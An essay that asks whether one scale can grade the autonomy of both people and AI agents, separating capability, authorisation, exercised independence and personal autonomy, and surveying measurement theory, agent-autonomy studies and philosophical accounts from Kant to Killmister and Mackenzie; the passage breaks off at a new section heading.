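# Degrees of autonomy in people and machines, and whether one scale can measure both

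## What is graded, and what a scale needs

Autonomy means self-government. Philosophers use the term personal autonomy for a person's governing her life by her own aims and reasons. Work psychologists use autonomy to mean discretion, the freedom a job gives its holder to decide what to do, how and when. Engineers use it for machines that run without an operator. These three uses are now all relevant to AI agents, systems built on an AI model that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal. AI agents do work that employees also do, and companies and researchers have begun to place them on level scales, numbered lists of descriptions that run from no autonomy to full autonomy. Whether one scale could cover both people and machines depends on which property it grades and what sort of numbers it produces.

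### One job, four workers

Suppose a laboratory runs the same tests on each new version of a language model it is training. Last week's version scored 71 per cent, and this week's scored 62. Someone has to find out whether the model got worse, the test file was altered, or the marking script misreads a new format.

A technician would follow a checklist: rerun the tests, compare the settings with last week's, and report any difference. A doctoral student would be told only to find out why, and would choose her own hypotheses and experiments and bring the results to a weekly meeting. The principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the group and is responsible for its funding, could investigate herself or decide that the test is poor and nobody should spend more time on it. An AI agent would be given the student's instruction in a typed sentence, with access to the code and the logs,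 and would have a diagnosis by morning.

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes researchers and its model Claude working out together why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It also describes how the company's staff advance. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

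On that ladder, the technician ranks lowest, the student next and the principal investigator highest, with the agent somewhere near the student. But the ladder is based on what an employer entrusts to people, and the same four workers rank differently on other questions. The details below are invented but not unusual.

| | Capability | Authorisation | Exercised independence | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
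| Technician | High: has run these tests for six years | The checklist and nothing else | Finished the list without a question | Chose the post for its regular hours and is content with it |
| Doctoral student | Fair, and slow | Any experiment within a small computing budget | Asked a colleague for help most days | A thesis topic she picked |
| Principal investigator | Low: has not touched the code for years | Anything, including dropping the question | Left nearly all of it to others | Her own research programme, bent towards what funders pay for |
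| AI agent | High for common faults, erratic for rare ones | May run anything on a test machine, may not restart training | Worked nine hours without a question | The sentence someone typed |

The technician ranks near the top of the first column and at the bottom of the second, while the principal investigator is the reverse. Calling one of them "more autonomous" therefore has no settled meaning unless we specify the column.

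### Four properties under one name

Capability is what a worker can do unaided, whether or not anyone allows it. Authorisation is what the worker may do without asking, and it makes up most of an employee's discretion. Exercised independence is how much the worker actually does without help, direction or approval. Personal autonomy, in the last column, is the hardest to observe.

Employers routinely separate capability from authorisation. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil start from the employee who could do a task alone but must still get approval first. They give every AI agent two ratings of five levels each, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets a ceiling, and then choose a permitted level at which they find the risk acceptable. The choice depends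 largely on whether people can undo a mistake. They can reverse a coding agent's changes to a source-code repository, but not an agent's commands to a chemical process. The company holds one of its own agents, which does data engineering, below its capability rating. The framework also lets a weaker system have more freedom than a stronger one if the weaker system's scope is narrow. The ceiling is a sensible policy, but authority can exceed capability, as it does for the principal investigator in the table, who has full authority over work she could not do herself.

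Capability can also change while permission stays the same. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. They showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. None of these models was allowed to carry out its proposal, so only capability increased. As Anthropic points out, it picked moments at which the human had room to improve, so the figures do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general.

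Two doctoral students of equal ability, under the same rules, may differ a good deal in exercised independence because one consults the supervisor every day and the other once a month. Something similar holds for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 (at the 99.9th percentile) between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, whereas an effect of capability alone should have produced a jump at each release. Authorisation may partly explain the growth, since new users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The task also matters, as Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification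 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product. On that view, it would be a mistake to assign a level to the model alone.

A designer can set much of this in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sketches five versions of an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request are the same in all five. In the first version, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search terms, while in the last the user only watches. The paper also describes an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has a great deal of independence and very little capability. The paper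 defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user's involvement. This falls between authorisation and exercised independence, because users can be more or less involved in practice than the designer intended.

Personal autonomy, the fourth property, differs in kind from the other three because it concerns where a person's aims come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind an act are independent and authentic. Authorisation is then closer to freedom. Two principal investigators could have the same skill, powers and working habits and study the same question, but one cares about it on reflection while the other took it up because a sponsor deceived him about its importance.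 They differ only in personal autonomy. The technician has almost no discretion but may still live by aims that she endorses, although some philosophers would want to know more about the conditions under which she chose.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, distinguished at least four meanings of autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express sovereignty over oneself. The capacity and the condition closely resemble capability and exercised independence. Rights are less like authorisation than they seem, because an employer or a developer grants authorisation and can withdraw it, whereas no one grants a person sovereignty over herself in that way.

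SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation for cars, calls "autonomous" a misnomer because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. The second reason seems better than the first, because obedience shows whose aim the system serves, whereas running on an algorithm is only a matter of how it works.

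Researchers have not agreed on which property of AI agents to grade. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) found that the field had no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares three schemes that researchers use, based respectively on the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role towards its user, and the user's role towards the agent. All three have five "levels of autonomy", so readers may compare a "level 3" in one scheme with a "level 3" in another that grades something else. Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations rely on tests of capability instead.

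### What the numbers allow

Once a grader has chosen a property, they still have to settle what the numbers mean. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types in 1946, and researchers still use his terms. The types differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. On an ordinal scale, they give only an order, like finishing places in a race. The places don't show whether the winner finished a second or ten minutes ahead of the runner-up, and any other rising series of numbers would record them equally well. An interval scale adds equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as that between 20 and 30, so averages make sense. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, as the Fahrenheit equivalents, 68 and 50, show. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration,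 also has a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit.

Verbal levels of autonomy are ordinal at best. Any increasing numbers would keep the levels in the same order. If five levels were numbered 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, the fourth level's number would no longer be twice the second's. Claims such as "level 4 is twice level 2" and "the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4" therefore describe only the labels.

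Averages fail for the same reason, though less visibly. Suppose agent A does three tasks at levels 1, 4 and 4, and agent B does them at levels 2, 3 and 3. A looks more autonomous, with an average of 3 against B's 2.7. With the other set of labels, A has 1, 8 and 8, and B has 6, 7 and 7. B now has the higher average, about 6.7 against 5.7, though neither agent has changed. A's median is higher under both sets of labels, at 4 against 3 and then 8 against 7. The ranking by average stays the same under every relabelling only when one agent has at least as large a share of its tasks at or above *every* level. A fails that condition because all of B's tasks reach level 2 and only two of A's do.

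Both practices are in use. In its study of agents in practice, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, then took the mean for each cluster of similar actions. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and automatically sending meeting reminders 7.6. The company set no fixed criteria for each score and calls the scores comparative indicators, not precise measurements. The gap between 7.7 and the 2.9 for moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory probably reflects a real difference, but the gap of 0.1 does not. Anthropic's later figures use a scale of automation levels, AL0 to AL5, from the research group Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" (AL4) 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI "collaborates".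 These figures avoid the difficulty with means, because a share at or above a level needs only an order and is the same however the levels are numbered.

SAE International declares its driving levels nominal. It denies that Level 4 is better or technically more advanced than Level 3, and it forbids fractions such as 2.5. The levels still seem to be ordered by how much of the driving the system does, so it may be fairer to call them ordinal for the division of labour and nominal for merit. SAE International also holds that manufacturers assign levels rather than measure them, because no set of tests could settle which level a system has. The level reflects what the manufacturer intends, so a car designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even during road trials in which a test driver supervises it throughout.

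Duration has a true zero, so minutes form a ratio scale of time, but not necessarily of autonomy. A faster version of Claude can do the same work in less time, and would then count as less independent if autonomy were measured in minutes. For this reason, Anthropic calls the length of a working stretch an imperfect proxy.

### The question, stated exactly

Can one ordering, or one number, compare a person with a machine, and on which of the four properties? An ordering requires that, of any two workers, one has at least as much of the property as the other. The comparisons must also be transitive, so that anyone who ranks above the student also ranks above everyone below her. A numerical scale needs equal steps as well, and a true zero if it is to show that one worker has twice as much of the property as another. Either kind of measure must also mean the same thing for people as for machines,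 a condition statisticians call measurement invariance.

One scale can sometimes measure both people and machines on capability at a single task. At each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Speedup is a ratio that applies equally to code written by a person or a machine. But it covers only one task, with a goal that someone else set, so the laboratory cannot use it to decide who would best explain the falling test scores.

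Two workers can be ranked by authorisation whenever one is allowed to do everything the other is. If the student is allowed to do everything the agent is, and also to spend money, she has more authorisation. But if the agent is also allowed to read logs that are closed to her, each has a permission the other lacks, and someone must decide which counts for more before the two can be ranked.

Counting interventions or questions is an imperfect way to measure how much independence a machine or person actually exercises. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, and a supervisor could likewise count a student's questions. But a session with a coding agent is hardly the same unit as a student's week, and a student who asks nothing may be stuck.

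It is uncertain whether machines belong on a scale of having aims of one's own. An AI agent might score zero, or it might have no score at all, just as a stone has no level of hunger. Which is right depends on what makes an aim someone's own, and on whether that comes in degrees even among people.

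## Personal autonomy: a threshold, a degree or several dimensions

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to govern herself by motives that are her own. Catriona Mackenzie, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), sorts the conditions they propose into two kinds. Competence conditions are the skills a person needs to act on her motives, such as self-control and the ability to weigh information. Authenticity conditions are what make those motives her own. Skills clearly come in degrees. It is harder to tell whether a motive can be partly a person's own, since some kinds of ownership are all-or-nothing and others can be partial.

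Every motive has causes the person did not choose, so an account of autonomy must also distinguish causes that undermine her autonomy from those that merely shape her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement about the plainest threats, usually illustrated by brainwashing and addiction, but calls the general distinction extremely elusive.

### Kant's autonomy of the will

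The ancient Greeks used "autonomy" mainly of cities that made their own laws. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant applied the word to the will. He described autonomy as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself", in the translation quoted in *A Critical Examination of the Concept of Autonomy in Law* (Dawson, 2024).

Kant's argument starts from freedom. Nothing outside a free will determines it, but a will that followed no law would act at random, so the law must come from the will itself. Kant counts a person's desires and situation as external to the will, so they cannot supply the law's content. That leaves only the requirement that the law hold for everyone. Kant concludes that a person must act only on principles that she could will as universal laws.

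The will's capacity to give itself the moral law does not depend on intelligence, education or temperament, so nobody can have more of it than anyone else. People differ in how they use it. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers. On the usual reading, he has this capacity as fully as an honest shopkeeper does, though he does not act from the moral law. Counting how often each man acted from duty would therefore measure differences in their conduct, but their autonomy would still be equal.

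Kant wrote about moral autonomy. Personal autonomy also covers choices that morality doesn't settle, such as whom to marry or what to study. According to *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (Penczek, 2024), the idea grew out of nineteenth- and twentieth-century reactions against Kant, and it means directing oneself according to one's individual identity. That identity consists of contingent facts about a person, which Kant had excluded from his account of autonomy. Once autonomy depends on these facts, some people can have more of it than others.

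### Desires that a person can stand behind

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that the ability to have desires about their desires distinguishes persons. He compared three drug addicts. The first craves the drug but wants even more not to be moved to act by this craving, and when he gives in, he acts against his own will. The second is glad to have the craving. The third has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but theorists of autonomy adopted the structure, in which a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly.

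For a single desire at a single moment, this test seems to give a yes or a no. Over a whole life, a person could be more autonomous by identifying with a larger share of the desires that move her, or by identifying with them more wholeheartedly. Either can increase without the other, and the second is a doubtful measure. Mackenzie argues that some ambivalence is an inescapable part of forming an identity. By this measure, a scientist torn between her research and her children would count as less autonomous because she cares about both.

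Gerald Dworkin's work, which culminated in a 1988 book, shifted the emphasis from a person's endorsement of her desires to the capacity behind it. He held that an autonomous person can reflect critically on her desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of her higher-order preferences. That capacity can be stronger or weaker, and a person can use it more or less often. Dworkin put no limit on what she may choose with it, so an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave.

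The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two faults that critics have found in the test of identification. The first is that "identify" is ambiguous, and both meanings cause problems. An addict can identify with a craving he hates if identifying with a desire means only acknowledging it as part of oneself. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous with respect to any fault they know they have. The second fault is a regress. A woman who grew up hearing that her opinions are worthless may approve of her own silence. To find out whether her approval is authentic, we would have to ask whether she endorses it, then whether she endorses that endorsement, and so on.

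Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, adds that theorists mean different things by endorsing a desire. Some mean wanting to have it, others seeing it as a reason to act, and others only not feeling alienated from it. She argues that certain people are counterexamples to all of these theories, and that two distinct forms of endorsement each contribute to autonomy. If she is right, endorsement itself is not a single quantity.

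John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, tries to stop the regress by looking at a person's history. On his test, a value or trait is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect adequately on it and on how she came to have it. She need not actually do the reflecting. One of the two principal investigators in the previous section took up his question because a sponsor deceived him about its importance. He may endorse his work today, but he would probably disown it if he learned how he came to it, in which case it fails the test. His colleague may have become interested in her question through a chance conversation, but her interest passes if she does not feel alienated from it when she recalls how it began.

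A trait either passes or fails Christman's test, although the alienation behind the test can be mild or severe. The test also depends on how the trait developed, so two people with identical present desires can differ in autonomy. This makes autonomy hard to observe, because the evidence concerns how a person would feel if they reflected on that history, which they may never do.

### Options and other people

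In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz thought of an autonomous person as part author of her own life. He said she must have the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Two of his examples show why the range has to be adequate. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to live on, but can choose only things like whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, and she must spend all her thought and strength on escaping it. Neither has much chance to shape a life, however well they reason, because his choices are all trivial and hers all concern survival.

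Raz held that a life can be more or less autonomous. Each of his conditions for autonomy comes in degrees, but increases in them don't all affect autonomy in the same way. A person who can choose from two hundred breakfast cereals is no more autonomous than a person who can choose from twenty. Raz used "options" to mean whole ways of living, such as a profession, parenthood or membership of a religious community. These depend on social practices, and only people with the necessary skills can take them up. Counting them would therefore be a poor way to measure autonomy, and someone has to judge which differences between options matter.

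Marina Oshana goes further and requires actual power over one's own life. On her account, prisoners, voluntary slaves and members of highly restrictive religious orders lack autonomy even if they accept their position on reflection. Mackenzie shares the intuition that people under someone else's control are missing something, but thinks the requirement is too strong because it seems to deny self-government to people who form their own plans and commitments under severe oppression. Christman avoids this problem by treating the social conditions as demands of justice and leaving them out of the definition of self-government.

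In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett gives a simpler graded account, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. Legal protection, a sense of her own worth and a capacity for critical reflection all make that harder, which is why, in his view, other philosophers have mistaken them for parts of autonomy. This account gives "more autonomous" a single meaning and needs no threshold. But the difficulty depends on who is trying and by what means. One person may resist threats and yield to flattery while another does the opposite, and Garnett's definition alone doesn't determine which of them is harder to subject. The definition also has the awkward consequence that a man whose phobia rules his days might be as autonomous as anyone, provided nobody exploits the phobia.

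### Lines across a graded property

Many philosophers accept that autonomy varies but still want to count nearly all adults as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates basic from ideal autonomy. A person has basic autonomy if she can answer for her conduct, think independently and speak on her own behalf. Ideal autonomy is a goal that few people, if any, may reach. A theory of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because basic autonomy carries legal responsibility and protection against paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good.

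John Rawls gave a clear model of such a status in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called it a range property and compared it to being inside a circle. Some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls applied the idea to moral personality, the capacities for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but he held that everyone who has the minimum is owed equal justice.

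In medicine, the question is usually whether a particular choice was autonomous. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, require that the patient act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. They treat intention as present or absent, while understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. An intentional choice counts as autonomous if it has a *substantial* degree of both. Requiring full understanding would prevent almost everyone from consenting to surgery. The threshold for "substantial" depends on the decision.

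Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), proposed that the threshold for competence should rise with the risk of the patient's choice. A patient found competent may decide for herself; otherwise, others may step in to protect her. Doctors must balance her freedom to choose against her protection, so the more harmful her choice looks compared with the alternatives, the better her decision-making must be. Suppose she has pneumonia that antibiotics would almost certainly cure. If she agrees to take them, she needs only a modest grasp of her situation. If she refuses and is likely to die, Buchanan and Brock would set a much higher standard.

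It follows that the same patient could be competent to consent to the antibiotics and, at the same time, not competent to refuse them. Critics find this absurd because deciding about the antibiotics means comparing taking them with not taking them, and she needs the same understanding whichever she prefers. They also suspect that a doctor could use the rule to declare any patient who disagrees with him incompetent and overrule her.

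The reply is that a judgement of competence settles whether others should accept a choice, and that accepting a refusal can have far worse consequences than accepting consent. This seems right about what doctors should do, but it doesn't show that refusing takes more ability. Beauchamp and Childress suggest instead that greater risk should raise the amount of *evidence* of competence doctors require, but not the level of ability, which depends on how difficult the decision is.

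A calculation shows that this could produce the same asymmetry. Let *p* be the probability that the patient meets a fixed standard of understanding. Let *H* be the harm of accepting her choice if she does not meet it, and *W* the wrong of overriding her if she does. To minimise expected loss, the doctor should accept her choice when (1 − *p*)*H* is less than *pW*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *W*). Suppose *W* is 10 units, and *H* is 1 for a mistaken consent and 100 for a mistaken refusal. The doctor should then accept her consent if he is more than about 9 per cent sure of her competence, and her refusal only if he is more than about 91 per cent sure. At 80 per cent he would accept her consent but question her refusal, though her understanding is the same in both cases. The certainty he needs depends on the stakes and does not measure her autonomy.

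Robertson (2018), in *Defending the Coherence and Practicability of Autonomy Through a Multi-Level Analytical Approach*, applies shifting thresholds well beyond the hospital. He argues that people are autonomous if they perform certain functions well enough, chiefly deciding for themselves what is valuable and living accordingly. What counts as enough varies with the stakes, the context and human limitations. He adds that different people can perform the same function in different ways. One person may work out what matters to her on long walks alone, and another only by arguing with her sister, so a checklist that included only one of these skills would underrate the person who lacked it.

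A threshold also needs a scope, and Mackenzie describes three: a single decision, a domain such as work or family, and a whole life. A person may be highly autonomous at work and dominated at home. An addict may be able to decide about a medical treatment even though his autonomy over his whole life is badly impaired.

### Killmister's four dimensions

The theories discussed so far mostly treat autonomy as a single property, with or without a threshold. Suzy Killmister (2018), in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, keeps the idea of self-government but divides it into four dimensions, to describe how a person is autonomous as well as how much. Her basic unit is the commitment. Someone who values honesty, believes that a train leaves at six or aims to learn Greek has committed herself to being or doing certain things, and she governs herself by taking on such commitments and honouring them.

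*Self-definition* concerns who she is. The better her values, beliefs and goals fit together, the more autonomous she is on this dimension.

*Self-realisation* concerns what a person does. It has an internal part, going from deliberation to intention, and an external part, going from intention to action. She falls short internally if she intends to do what she herself recognises as the worse option. She falls short externally if she intends to catch the six o'clock train but misses it because she is mistaken about the platform.

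*Self-unification* connects the two. It is high when a person's intentions and actions honour the commitments that come with her values, beliefs and goals, and when she succeeds in changing those attitudes as she means to. If she values honesty but intends to lie, then on Killmister's account she can restore unity by giving up either the intention or the value. Mitchell-Yellin, in a review of *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, doubts that the two options are on a par, because he thinks an intention has no authority independent of the person's values.

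*Self-constitution* is how far a person takes on commitments at all. She must have some values, beliefs or goals, be willing and able to deliberate and act seriously, and be able to bring her attitudes and actions together. This dimension concerns her life as a whole and has a minimum threshold, above which questions of consent, responsibility and respect arise. It also comes in degrees, so someone whose values and goals range more widely has more of it, and severe pain can lower it temporarily. Even the minimum can be partly met, because a person can satisfy one of the three requirements while falling short of another.

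Without self-constitution, a woman who gave up every value, goal and intention and drifted with events could count as highly autonomous. She would have no commitments to conflict with one another, so she would do no damage to her self-definition, self-realisation or self-unification. Killmister avoids this result by giving her a very low score on self-constitution. Mitchell-Yellin replies that coherence takes more than an absence of conflict, and that she should score low on the other dimensions too. His correction would matter to anyone who wanted to turn the dimensions into numbers. Counting conflicts would give her a perfect score, and measuring how many of her commitments she honours would be impossible because she has none.

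Manipulation is a harder problem for a theory built on coherence. If a hypnotist implanted a complete and harmonious set of values in someone, her self-definition could be excellent, yet intuitively she would not be autonomous. Killmister accepts that her theory cannot support this intuition and says that its rivals cannot either. She refuses to exclude attitudes that bypassed a person's own faculties, because doing so would exclude much of early childhood education, including the education that makes autonomy possible. This is a good objection to a rule about how attitudes are acquired, but it has less force against Christman's test, since an adult can remember learning to share at the age of four without feeling estranged from it. Another response is Mitchell-Yellin's view that a person values something only if her feelings follow her judgement of its worth over a period of time. On this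 view, the hypnotist's subject would not yet value anything new on waking.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie divides the concept differently and gives society a larger role. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life. It covers political and personal liberties as well as real opportunities, meaning what a person can in fact do and be with the resources she has. Mackenzie takes this account of opportunity from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on justice. Two women may both have the legal right to study medicine, but if only one has someone to look after her children, they differ in self-determination.

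*Self-governance* is having the skills to make choices that express or fit one's practical identity, which is one's sense of who one is and what one is committed to. Mackenzie adopts Christman's test for authenticity. She expands the usual list of skills, such as critical reflection and self-control, to include emotional skills, the ability to imagine oneself living differently, and the ability to learn about oneself in conversation.

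*Self-authorisation* means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. A person must see herself as answerable for her reasons, have enough self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and be recognised by others as an autonomous agent. An employee whose boss and colleagues abuse her daily may stop feeling entitled to run her own life, even though she keeps all her skills and legal rights. A self-authorising person must be ready to give reasons and to revise her views under questioning, but she may still defer to others, which some definitions rule out.

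That makes seven conditions, and Mackenzie says that each dimension can be realised to different degrees. But she asks for *appropriate* attitudes to oneself, because someone who never doubts the worth of her commitments may be arrogant. Past a certain point, more self-esteem would not mean more autonomy, so ranking people's autonomy by their raw scores on a self-esteem questionnaire could put them in the wrong order.

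The dimensions also influence one another. People with few opportunities may stop wanting what they cannot have, or never think of wanting it. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation. Limited self-determination then damages self-governance, and a person may appear content because she wants only what her circumstances allow.

Mackenzie uses "autonomy" for all three things because the concept is useful in many social practices, and concepts of this kind seldom have a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Dawson disagrees, arguing that autonomy simply means self-governance and that theorists have multiplied accounts of it by confusing the meaning of the word with the various things to which they apply it. Even if he is right about the word, those things can still vary separately, so anyone who wants to grade people's autonomy has to say which one they are grading.

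### A vow of obedience and an addiction

We can test both theories on two people whose autonomy philosophers dispute. The first is a woman with a good job and many friends who, after thinking about it for two years, joins a strict religious order. She promises to obey her superior in everything, including what she reads and when she sleeps, and she keeps the promise gladly. The second is a carpenter who is sure he wants to be a reliable father and do good work. He resolves every morning to stay sober, but he is drunk by most evenings.

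| Dimension | The woman under a vow | The carpenter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-definition | High: her values and goals fit together | High: so do his |
| Self-realisation | High: she does what she decides to do | Low: he intends to stay sober and drinks |
| Self-unification | High: her days express her faith | Low: his evenings betray what he values |
| Self-constitution | Reduced: she leaves most questions to someone else | Fair: wide-ranging aims, interrupted by drink |
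| Self-determination | Low under the vow, higher if she can really leave | High: he has work, money and legal freedom |
| Self-governance | High, if her values would survive reflection on their history | Mixed: authentic values, weak self-control |
| Self-authorisation | Depends on whether she still answers for her reasons | Mixed: he answers for himself but does not trust himself |

Killmister reaches a similar verdict on two stock characters, the contented slave and the deferential wife. The philosopher Thomas Hill introduced the second, a woman devoted to serving her husband, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* counts such self-abnegation among its "hard cases". Killmister rates both characters as highly autonomous locally, because their conduct fits their commitments, but deficient globally. She also finds them in a double bind. If the wife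 began to form her own opinions and aims, her self-constitution would rise, but the new aims would clash with her deference and reduce her local autonomy. Improvement on one dimension can thus bring a loss on another, at least for a time.

Mackenzie's theory gives more weight to the difference between a convent and a marriage that the wife cannot afford to leave. It also allows for religious commitment. The woman under a vow can remain self-authorising if she is willing to explain why she obeys and would reconsider if her reasons failed, but not if her superior's word ends all discussion, including of the vow itself.

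The dispute over such cases now looks easier to resolve. When Dworkin counts a willing slave as autonomous and Oshana does not, he is judging how the slave stands towards his own desires and she is judging how much control the slave has. Both can be correct. But a judge may still have to rule on whether the woman's gift of her house to the order was valid, and needs a threshold to do so, because a profile of seven entries does not settle that question. Mackenzie makes a similar point about other settings. She says that citizenship may require extensive liberties and opportunities but only modest skills in self-governance, while medical decisions may put most weight on self-governance and self-authorisation.

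The carpenter's case shows a gap in Mackenzie's list. His identity is authentic, and on a sober morning he has many of the skills he needs, but a particular decision conflicts with that identity. Penczek argues that Mackenzie needs a further condition for judging particular decisions, namely that they cohere with the person's practical identity. Mackenzie's definition of self-governance already mentions choices that fit one's identity, but it requires only the capacity to make them. Killmister's scheme has a clear advantage in this case because self-unification directly covers whether a decision fits the person's identity.

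An addict who is happy with his habit is a harder case. On Frankfurt's test his desire is his own, and many writers have held that such addicts do not lose autonomy as reluctant addicts do. *Addiction and autonomy* disputes this, arguing that many addicts may truly want the drug because their emotions are disordered, and that this disorder is part of their loss of control. Their autonomy would then be impaired even though they take the drug willingly. On Mackenzie's scheme the failure would be one of emotional skill, which a theory based only on endorsement leaves out.

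The woman has more self-realisation than the carpenter but less self-determination. Ranking their overall autonomy would therefore require weighting the dimensions, and whether anyone could justify the weights is part of the argument about a common scale.

### Unequal autonomy and equal respect

Many philosophers hold that people deserve equal respect because they are autonomous, which is a moral reason to be wary of grading people's autonomy. Richard Arneson pointed out in 1999 that the abilities that make up autonomy, such as reflecting on one's options and choosing sensibly among them, vary from person to person. If these abilities make a person's interests count, it seems that the interests of people with more ability should count for more. In that case, people could be equals only if something other than autonomy made them so.

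Kant avoided the problem by tying respect to a capacity that does not depend on anything contingent. Most of his modern followers tie it instead to an ordinary capacity for reflection, and Arneson replies that this capacity also varies.

He can be answered with the range property, since an ability can matter without more of it mattering more. A driver who barely passed her test has the same right to use the roads as one who made no mistakes. Similarly, everyone inside Rawls's circle has equal standing, wherever they are in it.

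Points at distances of 0.99 and 1.01 from the centre of a circle of radius 1 are close together, yet the range property of being inside the circle puts them in different classes and groups the point at 0.99 with the centre. We accept this in driving licences because the line is a convention that we could have drawn elsewhere. Equal respect is supposed to be more than a convention, so its defenders need to explain why the line falls where it does and why variation above it doesn't matter.

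In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman describes a capacity that could mark the threshold for personal autonomy. People continue with their projects partly because they themselves decided on them, and they can do this only if they give their own decisions a special authority. He suggests that the capacity to give decisions this authority is all or nothing, even if people exercise it to varying degrees. A person who reflects poorly still treats her plans as hers to keep or abandon. The suggestion is attractive because the threshold would then mark a difference in kind. But a small child who insists on finishing a tower because she said she would build one appears to have some of this capacity, and it seems to grow gradually from there. If so, Christman has found a better property for the threshold, but we still have to decide how much of it a person needs to count as autonomous.

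Another response is to stop basing equal respect on how autonomous people are. Mackenzie holds that people meet the conditions of autonomy to varying degrees, but that their standing as beings worthy of respect does not vary with degree or context. She borrows Stephen Darwall's distinction between the respect we owe to persons as such and the esteem they earn by character or achievement. According to Penczek, relational theorists, who stress the social conditions of autonomy, generally hold that every human being has a dignity that does not depend on how autonomous they are. On this view, Arneson's argument fails at its first step. Something other than autonomy must then explain why people are equals, but people with severe cognitive disabilities are not excluded. Rawls also left room for them, since he claimed only that the minimum capacity was sufficient for equal justice, not that it was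 necessary.

Differences in people's degree of autonomy might affect who may interfere with whom, even among equals. If some people judge their own good less well than others, the case for overriding their choices seems stronger, and a general ban on paternalism becomes harder to defend. Christman replies that when an adult is above the threshold, overruling her for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, even where the interference turns out to be justified. Mackenzie objects to the inference from reduced autonomy to permission to interfere. If other people's contempt has weakened someone's ability to govern her life, that is a reason to reform the conditions that weakened it and to support her, but it does not follow that anyone else may decide for her.

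## Measuring autonomy in psychology and at work

The philosophers' tests are hard to apply to large numbers of people. Psychologists ask easier questions, such as why a person does her work and how much of it she may decide for herself. The psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques asked managers how long they could let a subordinate work before checking his judgement, and medical teachers ask how closely they need to watch a trainee. These measures are all called autonomy or discretion, but a person can score high on one and low on another.

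### Reasons for acting

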